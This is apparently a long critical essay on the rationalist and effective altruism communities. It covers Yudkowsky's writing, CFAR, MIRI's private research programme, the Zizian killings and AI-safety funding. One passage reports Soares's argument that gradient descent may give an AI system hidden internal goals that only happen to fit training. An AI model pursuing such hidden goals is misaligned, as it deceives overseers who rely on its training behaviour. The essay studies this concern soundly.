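Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky published hundreds of essays on reasoning, science and AI, known as the Sequences. In *Rationalists*, a critical introduction to the movement, Kleske (2026) calls them its scripture. By 2010 Yudkowsky was also serialising *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction about a boy wizard who insists on evidence. Many chapters directed readers to LessWrong. Some of this recruiting was deliberate, since from about 2006 to 2012 MIRI's main work was building communities concerned with human survival and better reasoning.

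Yudkowsky's Sequences imply that an art of thinking better exists and that whoever masters it can join the few people shaping humanity's future. Brennan thinks this promise attracts people who want a trustworthy authority to change how they think and assign them a role. Yudkowsky has shown little interest in being that authority. He kept out of community-building projects from Benton House to Lightcone Infrastructure, which now runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, a Berkeley conference centre. Brennan adds that Yudkowsky surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and discourages social isolation.

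Yudkowsky did sometimes use his power over the LessWrong forum. A user called Roko described a future AI that would torture anyone who had heard of it and failed to help create it. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* recounts that Yudkowsky banned the topic and deleted the discussion, saying it had caused psychological damage. The article also calls him "a kind of prophetic hero" to some rationalists. Banning one topic is far from controlling people's lives, but Yudkowsky has also described himself as close to irreplaceable. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe, he wrote that humanity still had only one person able to compile it, although he had tried very hard to find a successor, and he considered this a sign of how badly things were going. At least one sympathetic reader thought the social pattern resembled a cult's.

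Yudkowsky had written about that danger fifteen years earlier in *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (2007). He argued that ordinary loyalty and hostility to outsiders are enough to make a group cultish, even if it has no hidden flaw. He compared resisting the tendency to running an air conditioner, which cools a house only while it is on. A good cause does not protect a group, and he thought the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand had shown that a commitment to reason does not either. He wanted people to ask how cultish a group is, and where. In science, for example, they could check how much of a belief rests on authority rather than experiment, and whether journals hide authors' names from reviewers.

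One reader replied that groups devoted to rationality have at least accepted a standard that critics can hold them to. Another answered that such groups can redefine rationality to exclude the critics' methods. Staff and visitors at the institute knew these essays well, and an early visitor reported considerable disagreement among them. This suggests that they were not simply obedient, but people can argue about many things while sharing the assumptions that brought them together.

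### Workshops and a winter ritual

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) turned the essays' ideas into four-day workshops, which cost about $3,900, according to Kleske. Participants learned exercises such as listing the "bugs" in their thinking and "double crux", in which two people who disagree look for a claim that would change both their minds. Some chapters of the Harry Potter story included requests for donations to CFAR, and its workshops led some participants to jobs at MIRI and the AI companies. In a 2021 discussion, one participant estimated that CFAR had become about 60 per cent a hiring ground for MIRI. Another replied that this had been true for several years but no longer was.

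A reader could come across Yudkowsky's ideas in a novel, practise them at a workshop and then work at the institute he founded. Some of the agreement among those who stayed probably arose because doubters left, as happens in other groups that are easy to leave.

CFAR worked on people's minds, as Leverage's psychology teams did, but it seems to have done less damage. Brennan reports that it mostly tried new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each, and dropped those that didn't seem to leave workshop participants happier and better off. But it occasionally blurred the line between developing a curriculum, managing staff and giving therapy.

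The community also has a holiday, Secular Solstice. Raymond Arnold, a web developer who now helps run LessWrong, created it in 2011 and first tried it with 19 friends in a New York apartment. Religion News Service's *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists grapple with AI doomsday* describes the gathering of 6 December 2025, when nearly 500 people filled a Berkeley theatre and sang along with a live band and a 28-person choir. Several people spoke about living in a possibly doomed world, including Yudkowsky, who said that "going insane because the world is ending is a skill issue." The programme moves from light to dark and back, and the organisers dimmed the chandeliers as the songs and speeches became more sombre. Near the darkest point Arnold told the audience, "I don't think we're gonna make it." The later songs were more defiant, and the lights came up again.

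Solstice is an example of what Kanter called communion. The guest list included researchers from MIRI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, so people who might compete or criticise one another at work spent the evening singing about the same hopes and fears. Sharing these feelings can sustain people who do frightening work, but it may also make it harder for someone to tell friends they no longer believe disaster is near.

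In the hostile personal essay *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) calls Solstice the movement's "principal feast day". Yet Solstice requires little of those who attend, and people who disagree attend openly. A director of the choir told Religion News Service that she was less pessimistic than Arnold. *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice*, by a Christian who works at an AI safety office, rejects the event's overarching narrative. The writer had gone to a Berkeley Solstice after about five people asked for the writer's opinion of it. Arnold thought it would be unhealthy to make pessimism about AI the theme every year, and a small minority in his feedback data had felt alienated or annoyed.

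### The mathematics of idealized agents

MIRI published its first technical agenda in 2014. *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* explains that MIRI's researchers believed early theoretical work would make it easier to design safe smarter-than-human systems later. They studied idealized agents, which are mathematical models of decision-makers. In the usual model, the agent is outside its environment but receives information from it and acts on it. A real AI system would be part of the world it reasons about and much smaller than that world. It would have to reason about itself, and its parts might work against each other. MIRI called the study of such systems "embedded agency".

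Logical induction, one of the institute's best-known results, deals with a small part of this problem. Standard probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of one, so it can't represent the uncertainty of a reasoner who hasn't yet finished a long calculation. Logical induction assigns reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probabilities as market prices and requires that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits at those prices while risking only a limited loss.

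In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the aim of the institute's research was "deconfusion", or becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. MIRI did not expect engineers to install the research in a product. Soares cited Yudkowsky's analogy of people trying to reach the Moon before they had calculus or Newton's mechanics. The post also quotes Anna Salamon, then CFAR's president and a member of MIRI's board, who said that without the idea of deconfusion MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane".

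MIRI set modern machine learning aside for two reasons. Most AI systems learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors. Soares argued that this selects for good results in training, but that the system may acquire internal goals that only happen to produce those results. For example, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans invented birth control. He also thought systems built this way would be too opaque to align, even if researchers made them much more robust. In 2017 the institute therefore began looking for entirely new foundations for optimisation as an alternative to gradient descent.

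Anybody can assess these arguments, and people who have never read the Sequences also worry about hidden goals. Fewer people shaped the response to them, since the new research directions came from ideas of Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Benya Fallenstein. MIRI had previously required new staff to match its research taste extremely closely, and in 2018 it still wanted a fairly close match. Soares warned applicants that they probably wouldn't enjoy the new work if the old work had not excited them. Most research groups hire this way to some extent, but it reduces the chance that a newcomer will say the group has chosen the wrong problem.

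Not everyone at MIRI followed Yudkowsky's and Soares's preferences. Evan Hubinger, then a MIRI researcher, published an overview in 2020 of 11 proposals for making advanced machine-learning systems safe. He now leads alignment science at Anthropic.

### Research kept private

The 2018 post also announced that MIRI would make its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless staff made a specific decision to release them. Soares gave several reasons:

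- Explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and MIRI thought it was in a hurry.
- A good theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, as probability theory had helped researchers develop machine learning, and nobody could tell in advance which insights would do so.
- Researchers who expected to publish held back from ideas that might prove dangerous. They reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and at closed retreats.
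- Few outsiders seemed to want the work at that stage. Soares compared it to Michael Faraday's notebooks on electricity, which were of little use to most people until James Clerk Maxwell turned their contents into equations.

He openly acknowledged that he expected MIRI to find it substantially harder to recruit, raise money and get scientific feedback from visitors and outside researchers. He also acknowledged that, for the time being, people had to judge the work's value mostly from abstract arguments, with little practical demonstration to support them. Without demonstrations or outside readers, the main remaining check on the work was the judgement of people who had joined because they found the approach promising.

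The programme lasted about four years. In December 2019 MIRI still described "steady progress", though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He could not tell whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Outside researchers had not seen the work, so they could not help to answer that question.

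Isolation may also have helped MIRI move away from its 2017 programme. During the pandemic, many of its researchers lived and worked together in quiet rural places, and they reported faster feedback and more changes of direction, of which this was the largest. Unlike many research organisations, MIRI also admitted failure publicly to donors who had just given it several million dollars.

MIRI (2024) says it pulled back from alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and turned to public awareness and governance in 2023. By its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its top priority was "broad public communication and policy change". Its leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop the most advanced development for a long period. In 2018, Soares had written that MIRI was not trying to persuade anyone and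 that its strength was research. One staff member published her disagreement in a footnote to the new strategy, arguing that MIRI could still contribute most through research over the longer term.

### Whether outside review would have helped

MIRI had received a critical outside review before it began the private programme. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, commissioned reviews of five results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI considered among its best. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) reports that the funder's technical advisers thought the agenda had limited potential to reduce risk compared with other research. They also agreed that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning, which trains large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years.

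Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 anyway, citing MIRI's early role in describing the alignment problem and the chance that its research would improve. A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years. One reason was a very favourable review of logical induction by an outside machine-learning researcher, so not all expert opinion was negative. The 2016 reservations did little to visibly change MIRI's direction. In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a programme that also avoided gradient descent, and then made that programme much harder to review.

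More review of the same sort might have changed little, because reading papers could not settle the disagreement. The advisers doubted that the theory would help with deep learning, while MIRI's leaders doubted that anyone could make advanced deep-learning systems safe and so saw the advisers' objection as a reason to look for an alternative. Deep learning has since driven most of the progress in AI, as in the advisers' scenario, but alignment methods remain imperfect, and MIRI's pessimism about them may still prove right.

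Outside review of the private work could have been more useful. A mathematician with access to it might have found a flaw in the theory or a better way to carry out the plan. MIRI could have arranged this confidentially, without publishing anything it feared would speed up AI. The review might not have ended the programme in 2018 or 2019, but it would have reduced MIRI's dependence on the hopes of two people.

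### Jessica Taylor's account

Taylor, the AI researcher who told Brennan that rationalists outsource their thinking, worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. She wrote *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) after reading Zoe Curzi's essay on Leverage, and says in it that she had kept quiet largely out of fear. She describes colleagues who worked on secret projects and were told not to ask one another what they were doing, in case the answer revealed that a secret project existed. She also says that people discouraged her from publishing a post about when advanced AI might arrive, arguing that open discussion could bring it sooner. She connects her own severe mental health problems with this atmosphere and with the belief that the world's survival might depend on a few people nearby.

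Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the most widely read rationalist writers, replied that Taylor had left out the main cause, which he said was the influence of a former head of MIRI who had become one of its harshest critics. Yudkowsky also criticised the omission. Taylor answered in *Occupational Infohazards*, reporting that her first post had more than 200 points on LessWrong before Alexander's comment and had since fallen to 61, while his comment had reached 382. The scores are consistent with readers learning something that changed their minds or with readers deferring to a writer they trusted.

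Soares said he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experience as she remembered it, though his recollection differed. He also worried that a reply from a former employer would discourage others from speaking. Separately, an anonymous writer claimed that CFAR staff spent most of their time together and looked down on outsiders. Former colleagues disputed this, and one said their friendships outside the community had grown stronger during the job. Another participant guessed that an ordinary American would be at least ten times more horrified by life on Leverage's psychology team in 2018 and 2019 than by life at MIRI or CFAR.

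A comment thread cannot establish what made one person ill. Taylor's description of secrecy is easier to accept because MIRI announced the policy itself. Soares believed the policy freed researchers to think, though Taylor found it isolating. She has also said that MIRI's good publications became much rarer after 2017 and that she doubts its private work matched its earlier public work. She acknowledges that disillusionment may have led her to exaggerate the change.

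### What happens to a field when its star dies

The best quantitative evidence that eminent people steer research comes from biomedicine. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still active in research. They used an algorithm to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked, based on keywords, titles and abstracts rather than on who cited or collaborated with whom. They then compared how much publication in each subfield changed after the death with how much it changed over the same years in similar subfields whose leading scientist had lived, 31,142 in all.

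Articles by the dead scientist's former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent, while articles by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Within five years, this increase had made up for the co-authors' decline. The increase was largest, at about 38 per cent, for articles that later ranked in the top 1 per cent by citations. Most of the new authors came from outside the subfield. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas and were less likely to cite the dead scientist.

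The stars rarely kept outsiders out directly. Only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on the panels that judge federal grant applications, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. The rise was greater after a more eminent scientist died. It also appeared smaller where researchers formed a close-knit group or where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels, but these comparisons are less certain and don't establish cause.

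Nobody can make the same comparison for MIRI, because it is a single institute with a living founder. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to other fields, and suggest that leadership may change more easily where people work alone or in very small groups, as MIRI's mathematicians often did. Yudkowsky's prominence also did not keep others out of AI safety. By 2018 larger and richer organisations were working on it, and Soares praised Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, for tackling the core problem in a different way. Yudkowsky's influence on the choice of problems was strongest inside MIRI, where it worked mainly through who wanted to join and whom the institute hired.

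The study also does not show that a dominant figure is bad for science. The newcomers' total output did not grow, because they shifted effort from other subjects, and the researchers note that gatekeeping may help a young field build on shared assumptions. Alignment was a young field in the 2000s, when few people besides Yudkowsky worked on it.

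## The Zizians, a splinter group linked to six deaths

A few people who had once hoped to work with MIRI and CFAR became some of their harshest critics. Outsiders call them the Zizians, after Ziz LaSota, a computer engineer from Alaska who moved to the Bay Area in 2016 to work on AI safety. The people themselves do not use the name, and they deny having a leader or being a group. Six people died between November 2022 and January 2025 in events that investigators link to them. Prosecutors have brought charges in several states, but no court has convicted anyone of the killings.

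### From the boats to the Vallejo lot

LaSota was an avid reader of LessWrong and of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story, and she attended CFAR workshops. Because Bay Area rents were high, she and some fellow effective altruists decided to live on the water. They began on sailboats at the Berkeley Marina, and in 2017 LaSota started recruiting for what she called the Rationalist Fleet. Its crew sailed a Second World War tugboat from Alaska to a harbour south of San Francisco, struggled to maintain it and eventually abandoned it.

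LaSota was also developing a theory that the two hemispheres of the brain are separate people, who may differ in gender and in whether they are good. She and some friends experimented with "unihemispheric sleep", an attempt to put one half of the brain to sleep while the other stays awake. One of the friends died by suicide in 2018. An anonymous rationalist blamed the practice, and LaSota wrote that the friend had not done it correctly.

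By 2019 LaSota had become disillusioned with the Berkeley organisations. According to Read, someone senior at CFAR had told her she was probably "net negative" for the effort to make AI safe. She and her friends accused MIRI and CFAR of misusing donations, discriminating against trans women and ignoring the welfare of animals. In November 2019 four of them, in robes and masks, blocked the entrance to a CFAR reunion at a retreat north of San Francisco. Police wrongly believed the protesters had guns, and a group of children was staying at the site. Officers arrested all four, then mistook a maintenance worker for a fifth protester with a hatchet, and a SWAT team went in to evacuate the retreat. The protesters accused CFAR staff of lying to the police to provoke the raid. They sued the county for wrongful arrest and excessive force, but a court dismissed the case.

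Several of them later moved into trailers and converted trucks on a lot in Vallejo, California. Its owner, Curtis Lind, had kept a boat in the same harbour. They allegedly stopped paying rent during the pandemic, and he sued for the money and moved to evict them.

### The deaths and the court cases

On 15 November 2022, a few days before the eviction was due, Lind went to the lot to fix a water leak. By his own account, several people beat and stabbed him, leaving him blind in one eye. He shot two of them, killing Emma Borhanian, 31, who had taken part in the 2019 protest. Prosecutors charged two of Lind's alleged attackers with her murder under California's felony murder rule. Under this rule, people can be guilty of murder if their crime leads to a death, even if the victim of the crime fired the shot. Doubts about one defendant's fitness for trial have delayed the case, which is now due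 to start in January 2027.

Richard and Rita Zajko, aged 72 and 69, died of gunshot wounds at their Pennsylvania home on 31 December 2022. Their daughter Michelle had become friends with LaSota that year. In June 2026, a county prosecutor charged Michelle with two counts of first-degree murder and with conspiracy (Keays, 2026, *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont*). The prosecutor said he was certain that she had been in the house and had arranged the deaths, but he did not know who her co-conspirators were and did not say who had fired the shots. In a 2025 letter to the media, she had written, "I didn't murder my parents."

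Lind survived the 2022 attack and became an important witness against his former tenants. On 17 January 2025 someone stabbed him to death outside the lot. Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder, a 22-year-old data scientist, and allege that he killed Lind to stop him from testifying.

Three days later, David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, stopped a car in northern Vermont. Teresa Youngblut was driving, and her passenger was Ophelia Bauckholt, a German mathematician who had worked as a trader in New York. Prosecutors say that Youngblut drew a handgun and fired at least twice, and that Bauckholt tried to draw one too. Maland and Bauckholt both died. Youngblut has pleaded not guilty, and the federal government is seeking the death penalty.

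Her lawyers dispute the official version of the stop. Early law-enforcement accounts said a government database listed Bauckholt's visa as expired. Elder-Connors (2026) reports in *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* that, according to the defence, agents knew the visa was valid and still tried to detain the pair for "alien smuggling". Her lawyers also questioned the "accuracy and forthrightness" of the agents' accounts in a filing quoted by Keays (2026) in *‘Substantial concerns’*. By then they had waited 18 months for the government's evidence and feared that recordings on officers' private phones might disappear, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026). The court held its first hearing in more than a year on 28 September 2026. Keays (2026) reports in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*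 that the judge decided to supervise the sharing of evidence herself and set another hearing for 23 November.

None of the known charges against LaSota concerns a killing. Police arrested her in Maryland in February 2025, after a landowner found her trying to camp on his property. She has faced trespassing, gun and drug charges there. A federal grand jury later indicted her for possessing firearms as a fugitive, which carries up to 15 years in prison, and she pleaded not guilty. In March 2026 her lawyer asked to have her fitness to stand trial assessed, and the judge agreed. By 12 November she was set to represent herself (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*).

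The six deaths usually counted occurred in quite different circumstances. Two of the dead, Borhanian and Bauckholt, were associates of the group, and Lind shot Borhanian in what he said was self-defense.

### A stricter version of the parent's beliefs

LaSota and her friends kept the ideas they had learned in Berkeley and accused the institutions there of failing to live by them. Effective altruists care about animal suffering. LaSota took that concern further, regarding every being capable of sentience as a person and eating meat as mass murder. MIRI wanted to give a future AI the right goals. The flyer from the 2019 protest, which Read reproduces in part, includes the line "What is alignment but morality?" and implies that an institute with bad morals cannot do this. Yudkowsky's fiction promotes "heroic responsibility", the idea that a person remains responsible for an outcome even after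 handing the problem to the proper authority. Someone who takes that literally may feel bound to act when a court or a charity does not.

Wallis's account of schism fits well here, since a dissenter can claim to be the better rationalist without an appointment or a revelation. Read quotes a semi-sympathetic blogger's summary of LaSota's theory of hemispheres, which holds that about one person in 20 has one good hemisphere and one in 400 has two, while everyone else is neutral or evil and lets corrupt social norms control them. Anyone who accepts this theory has a reason to discount most critics before hearing them, much as people in an echo chamber do.

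The schism was incomplete, however. Breakaway groups usually found a rival organisation and compete with the parent for members, but this group never built a rival to MIRI and mostly withdrew after 2019. The parent had also begun to push LaSota out before she denounced it. Still, some of those involved continued to measure themselves against the founder, Yudkowsky. After his arrest, Snyder dictated a letter of about 1,500 words to reporters, addressing it to Yudkowsky and describing himself as a former follower. Yudkowsky refused to read it, saying, "Audience should not be a reward for crime."

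### From refusing threats to escalating them

Brennan attributes the violence mainly to "an obscure version of decision theory" under which the group should always escalate when threatened. The theory began as a respectable answer to a real puzzle about blackmail.

Under causal decision theory, a standard account of rational choice, a person should take the action with the best effects from now on. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to publish a woman's secret, which would cost her $10,000, unless she pays $1,000. Once she has received the threat, paying is cheaper, so she should pay. But a blackmailer who foresees that she will pay has a reason to threaten her. Under timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky set out in 2010, she should choose as though she were determining the result of her reasoning everywhere it matters, including in the blackmailer's prediction of what she will do. If she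 would refuse, a blackmailer who understands this gains nothing from the threat and will probably leave her alone.

The argument depends on how many threats refusal prevents. Refusing costs her $10,000 whenever somebody carries out a threat anyway, while paying costs $1,000 per threat. Refusal is therefore better only if it cuts the number of threats by more than nine-tenths. In general, for a demand D and a harm H, refusal is better only if someone who refuses receives fewer than D/H times as many threats as someone who pays.

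Turning the argument into a rule of always escalating requires at least three changes, each of which removes something that made the argument work.

1. **The condition disappears.** "Refuse when refusal deters" becomes "never yield". Deterrence works only on people who can predict the refusal and who care about it. An officer who stops an unfamiliar car knows nothing of the driver's decision theory, so the driver's policy cannot have influenced the decision to stop it.
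2. **"Threat" comes to cover any pressure.** A blackmailer gains nothing by publishing the secret and does it only to make threats credible. A landlord who evicts tenants for unpaid rent gets his land back whether or not they give in. Their defiance does not remove his reason to evict them, and so the argument about blackmail does not apply to him.
3. **Attack replaces refusal.** The woman in the example merely keeps her money. Violence adds new costs of its own and gives the other side a new reason to fight. Police forces and courts also have a policy of not yielding to force, and they can bring far more of it.

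The resulting rule also fails by the standard of timeless decision theory, in which an agent considers what would happen if everyone who reasons as she does also acted as she does. If two drivers heading straight at each other both commit to never swerving, they will crash, so a driver who knew that the other reasoned exactly as she did would have to reject the rule.

Errors like these are harder to find in a long chain of argument that one's friends accept than in a worked example. Rationalists prize "agency", a readiness to act on one's goals even if that breaks the rules. Brennan thinks it becomes dangerous when combined with acting on every implication of an idea. Read adds that rationalists have trained themselves out of saying "that sounds nuts" without a point-by-point rebuttal. Yet if an argument concludes in favour of stabbing somebody, that is good evidence that one of its steps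 is wrong, even if nobody can yet say which.

The doctrine's role in causing the deaths is much less certain. Brennan points out that members argued for it seriously for years before any violence, but calls any account of the group's inner life speculative. Prosecutors say Lind's murderer wanted to silence a witness, a motive that doesn't depend on decision theory. People who are in debt, short of sleep and facing eviction may also turn violent because of those pressures. The doctrine could have made violence seem principled to people who already had a motive.

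### Comparison with violent religious movements

Scholars of violence in new religious movements focus more on a group's situation than on its doctrine alone. *Cults, Religion, and Violence* (2002), a collection edited by David Bromley and J. Gordon Melton, stresses that such violence usually develops through interaction between a movement and its opponents. Bromley describes a conflict that intensifies until each side believes it cannot survive if it tolerates the other. In the same book, Lorne Dawson argues that charismatic authority is precarious, and that a leader who feels it slipping may demand more of followers, exaggerate outside dangers or move the group away from critics. Catherine Wessinger, in *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (2000), distinguishes among groups that outsiders attack, fragile groups that turn violent when internal trouble and opposition endanger their ultimate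 goal, and revolutionary groups that see violence as their task. She considers a rigid division of the world into good and evil a warning sign.

Isolation is the group dynamic that best describes the Zizians. They lived on boats and then in trailers. Bauckholt reportedly left a well-paid job in 2023, which put her visa extension at risk, and cut off her friends that autumn. Youngblut reportedly lost contact with friends in May 2024. After the Vermont shooting, investigators found phones wrapped in foil, apparently to prevent tracking.

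Wessinger's dualism also appears in the theory of good hemispheres and in the flyer's promise that good would "punish all those who would build" hell.

Conflict with the authorities only partly explains the violence. The 2019 arrests embittered the protesters, as their blog posts show, and came close to the pattern Bromley describes. But the authorities never besieged the group afterwards the way federal agents besieged the Branch Davidians, and for long periods the police barely pursued it. Three of the dead were Lind, a landlord, and the Zajkos, the parents of an associate, and research on confrontations between movements and the state does little to explain why anyone would kill them.

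Dawson's idea of a threatened leader fits this case least well. LaSota had lost standing in Berkeley, but Dawson's theory concerns a leader's hold on followers, and there is no good evidence that her friends had begun to doubt her. It is also unclear whether she directed them. Her prominence as a writer does not establish that she did, though prosecutors may produce evidence of it at trial.

The group's size also limits the comparison. The classic theories draw on settled communities with dozens or hundreds of members, many of which ended in a single catastrophe. The deaths connected with the Zizians took place in three states over 26 months and involved a few people who moved around, which looks more like a small militant underground than Jonestown. As with Harvey's factors, finding these features afterwards does not show that they would have predicted the violence.

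### A suspect who knew LaSota through her blog

Theories of coercive control explain extreme acts by what a group does to its members through isolation, exhaustion, surveillance and dependence. Snyder is a difficult case for them because, according to Brennan, he seems to have had little contact with LaSota before his arrest beyond reading her blog. Brennan concludes that the beliefs themselves can lead to violence.

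That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Read notes that Snyder and Youngblut had applied for a marriage licence in Washington state in November 2024, two months before the killings in Vallejo and Vermont. Someone who had little contact with LaSota could still have been close to the people around her, and Barker found that established members do much of the persuading of newcomers. If the prosecutors are right about the motive, the killer also cared what happened to the two people awaiting trial, which suggests loyalty to particular people as well as agreement with a text. Snyder has not been convicted, and the extent of his ties may become clearer in court.

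The case shows a weakness in any theory that requires a closed group. A blog's readers are an audience, in Stark and Bainbridge's terms, and can adopt its doctrine without making any of the sacrifices Kanter described or being watched by other members. They also lack any restraint those members might provide.

### Warnings and missed chances

Some people in Berkeley recognised the danger early. LaSota's strange beliefs and her behaviour at earlier events led Anna Salamon of CFAR to try to keep her out of a fellowship, but a committee overruled Salamon. CFAR stopped inviting LaSota only after more of its staff raised concerns. After the 2019 protest, an anonymous rationalist published a website that warned about LaSota and coined the name "Zizians".

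These measures protected events and informed people who already trusted the community. They did less for people drawn to LaSota. She had told them that MIRI and CFAR were corrupt, so they could take a warning from supporters of those organizations as further proof. Bauckholt had attended a CFAR event in 2019 but still withdrew from her friends four years later, long after the warnings became public.

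Exclusion also did not settle who would help the people most likely to follow LaSota. A CFAR employee said LaSota sought out vulnerable and isolated trans women, many of them autistic. Brennan observes that trans people often lose their families' support, so a dysfunctional group can feel like a refuge. One of Brennan's interviewees thought early rationalists had helped struggling newcomers become independent, then "pulled the ladder up behind them" once their own lives were in order. Brennan is not sure this is right, because the early community also had failures and the present one still supports many struggling people.

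The authorities had better opportunities to intervene than any charity did. LaSota missed court dates over the 2019 protest, and in August 2022 Borhanian reported that LaSota had drowned in a boating accident. Police found her alive at the Vallejo lot that November, after the attack on Lind. According to a write-up quoted by Read, officers knew of a warrant for her arrest but let her go because she said she needed a hospital. Pennsylvania police arrested her in January 2023, during the Zajko investigation, for disorderly conduct and obstruction. A court later released her on $10,000 bail with no money down, and in December she failed to appear. Authorities in three counties each knew part of the story, but the people who could have connected those parts were mostly writing about it online. It is impossible to say whether holding LaSota would have saved anyone, since nobody has charged her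 with a killing.

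## Effective altruism, its funders and the FTX collapse

Nobody in effective altruism has the hold over members that Geoff Anders had at Leverage, and members argue with one another constantly on public forums. But most people who work on AI safety outside the AI companies and governments depend on a few donors for their salaries.

The movement took its name around 2011 in Oxford, where the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord were urging people to give more and to choose charities based on evidence. In the United States, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007. GiveWell later partnered with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Their partnership became Open Philanthropy, the funder that supported MIRI despite its own advisers' doubts. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient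 Giving in November 2025. It still funds global health and animal welfare, but over the past decade it also became the main funder of work on AI risk.

### Who pays for AI safety

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers, estimates what each grantmaker gave to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
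| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m | Tuna and Moskovitz |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | Donors whom it advises |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | Jaan Tallinn |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Its own investments and donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Its stake in OpenAI |
| Six smaller funders | $29m | $50m | Various |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 per cent of the money in 2025 and will supply about 56 per cent in 2026. Both shares are rough because some grants are counted twice when one funder passes money to another, the 2025 figure for Coefficient includes only grants it has published, and the forecast for Longview doubles its figure for the first half of the year. The list also leaves out what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety staff.

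Coefficient Giving's spending on technical research alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to chief executive Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Berger warned that its AI giving might not grow dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time helping to start new organisations. By September, however, Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion across all its causes (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

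For most of 2022 the field had a second large funder, the FTX Future Fund, which drew on the fortune of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. The fund opened in February, and AI was among its priorities. It had committed more than $160 million by September, but it collapsed in November.

Coefficient became the dominant funder without pushing other donors out, since few philanthropists took AI risk seriously when it began funding the field in 2015. Some of its early grants went to projects that had barely started. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a students' side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, admits between 4 and 7 per cent of applicants, and reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work in the field. Without Coefficient, the field would probably have been smaller, and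 nobody can say whether it would also have been more varied.

### How a field narrows without orders

The range of ideas narrows before anyone submits an application. A researcher who needs a salary looks at what the main funder has paid for, reads its calls for proposals and asks friends what it liked. If an idea seems unlikely to appeal to the funder, the researcher drops it and writes up another. The funder never learns of the dropped idea, so its staff may want unusual proposals and still see few of them.

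Grant records give some idea of the signals applicants receive. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* cites a LessWrong analysis of $28 million in technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy had recorded for 2024. Evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do, received 68 per cent of the money. Open Philanthropy had asked for benchmark proposals in late 2023, so the concentration was largely deliberate, and arguably a good choice. The record is also incomplete, and if the missing grants went to other kinds of work, the funding was less narrow than it appears. But anyone planning an application in 2025 could see that evaluations and benchmarks had received most of the recorded money.

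In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, a popular LessWrong post, Braun (2026) complained that jobs and funding favour unambitious safety research. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, partly disagreed. He was glad that people had tried some ambitious theoretical work, but he thought the long effort to understand the inner workings of neural networks had probably hurt the field by occupying people who could have done something better. If he is right, some of the narrowing comes from the field dropping poor ideas. Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025, though that does not make him wrong.

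Newcomers narrow the field further by starting with the conclusions of people they respect, because a 23-year-old cannot work out from first principles whether AI is more dangerous than engineered pandemics or which research might help. Joey (2022), in *Deference Culture in EA*, reports often talking to highly involved members who still defer on which cause and career to choose, without having investigated either. He traces the habit partly to GiveWell, which sensibly taught donors that evaluating charities takes a full-time team. One reader described a different experience, saying that she relied on others to save time and checked for herself as soon as the stakes justified it.

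Finally, people treat the resulting agreement as evidence. A newcomer who asks a dozen researchers about the main danger and hears the same answer each time will probably become more confident, although several of them may have got it from the same essay. Grantmakers talk to those researchers too, and may conclude that their own priorities were right and fund more of the same. *Ingroup Deference* argues that it makes little sense for effective altruists to defer to one another's judgement. They came together around the goal of doing the most good, which gives outsiders no particular reason to trust their unusual beliefs about other things.

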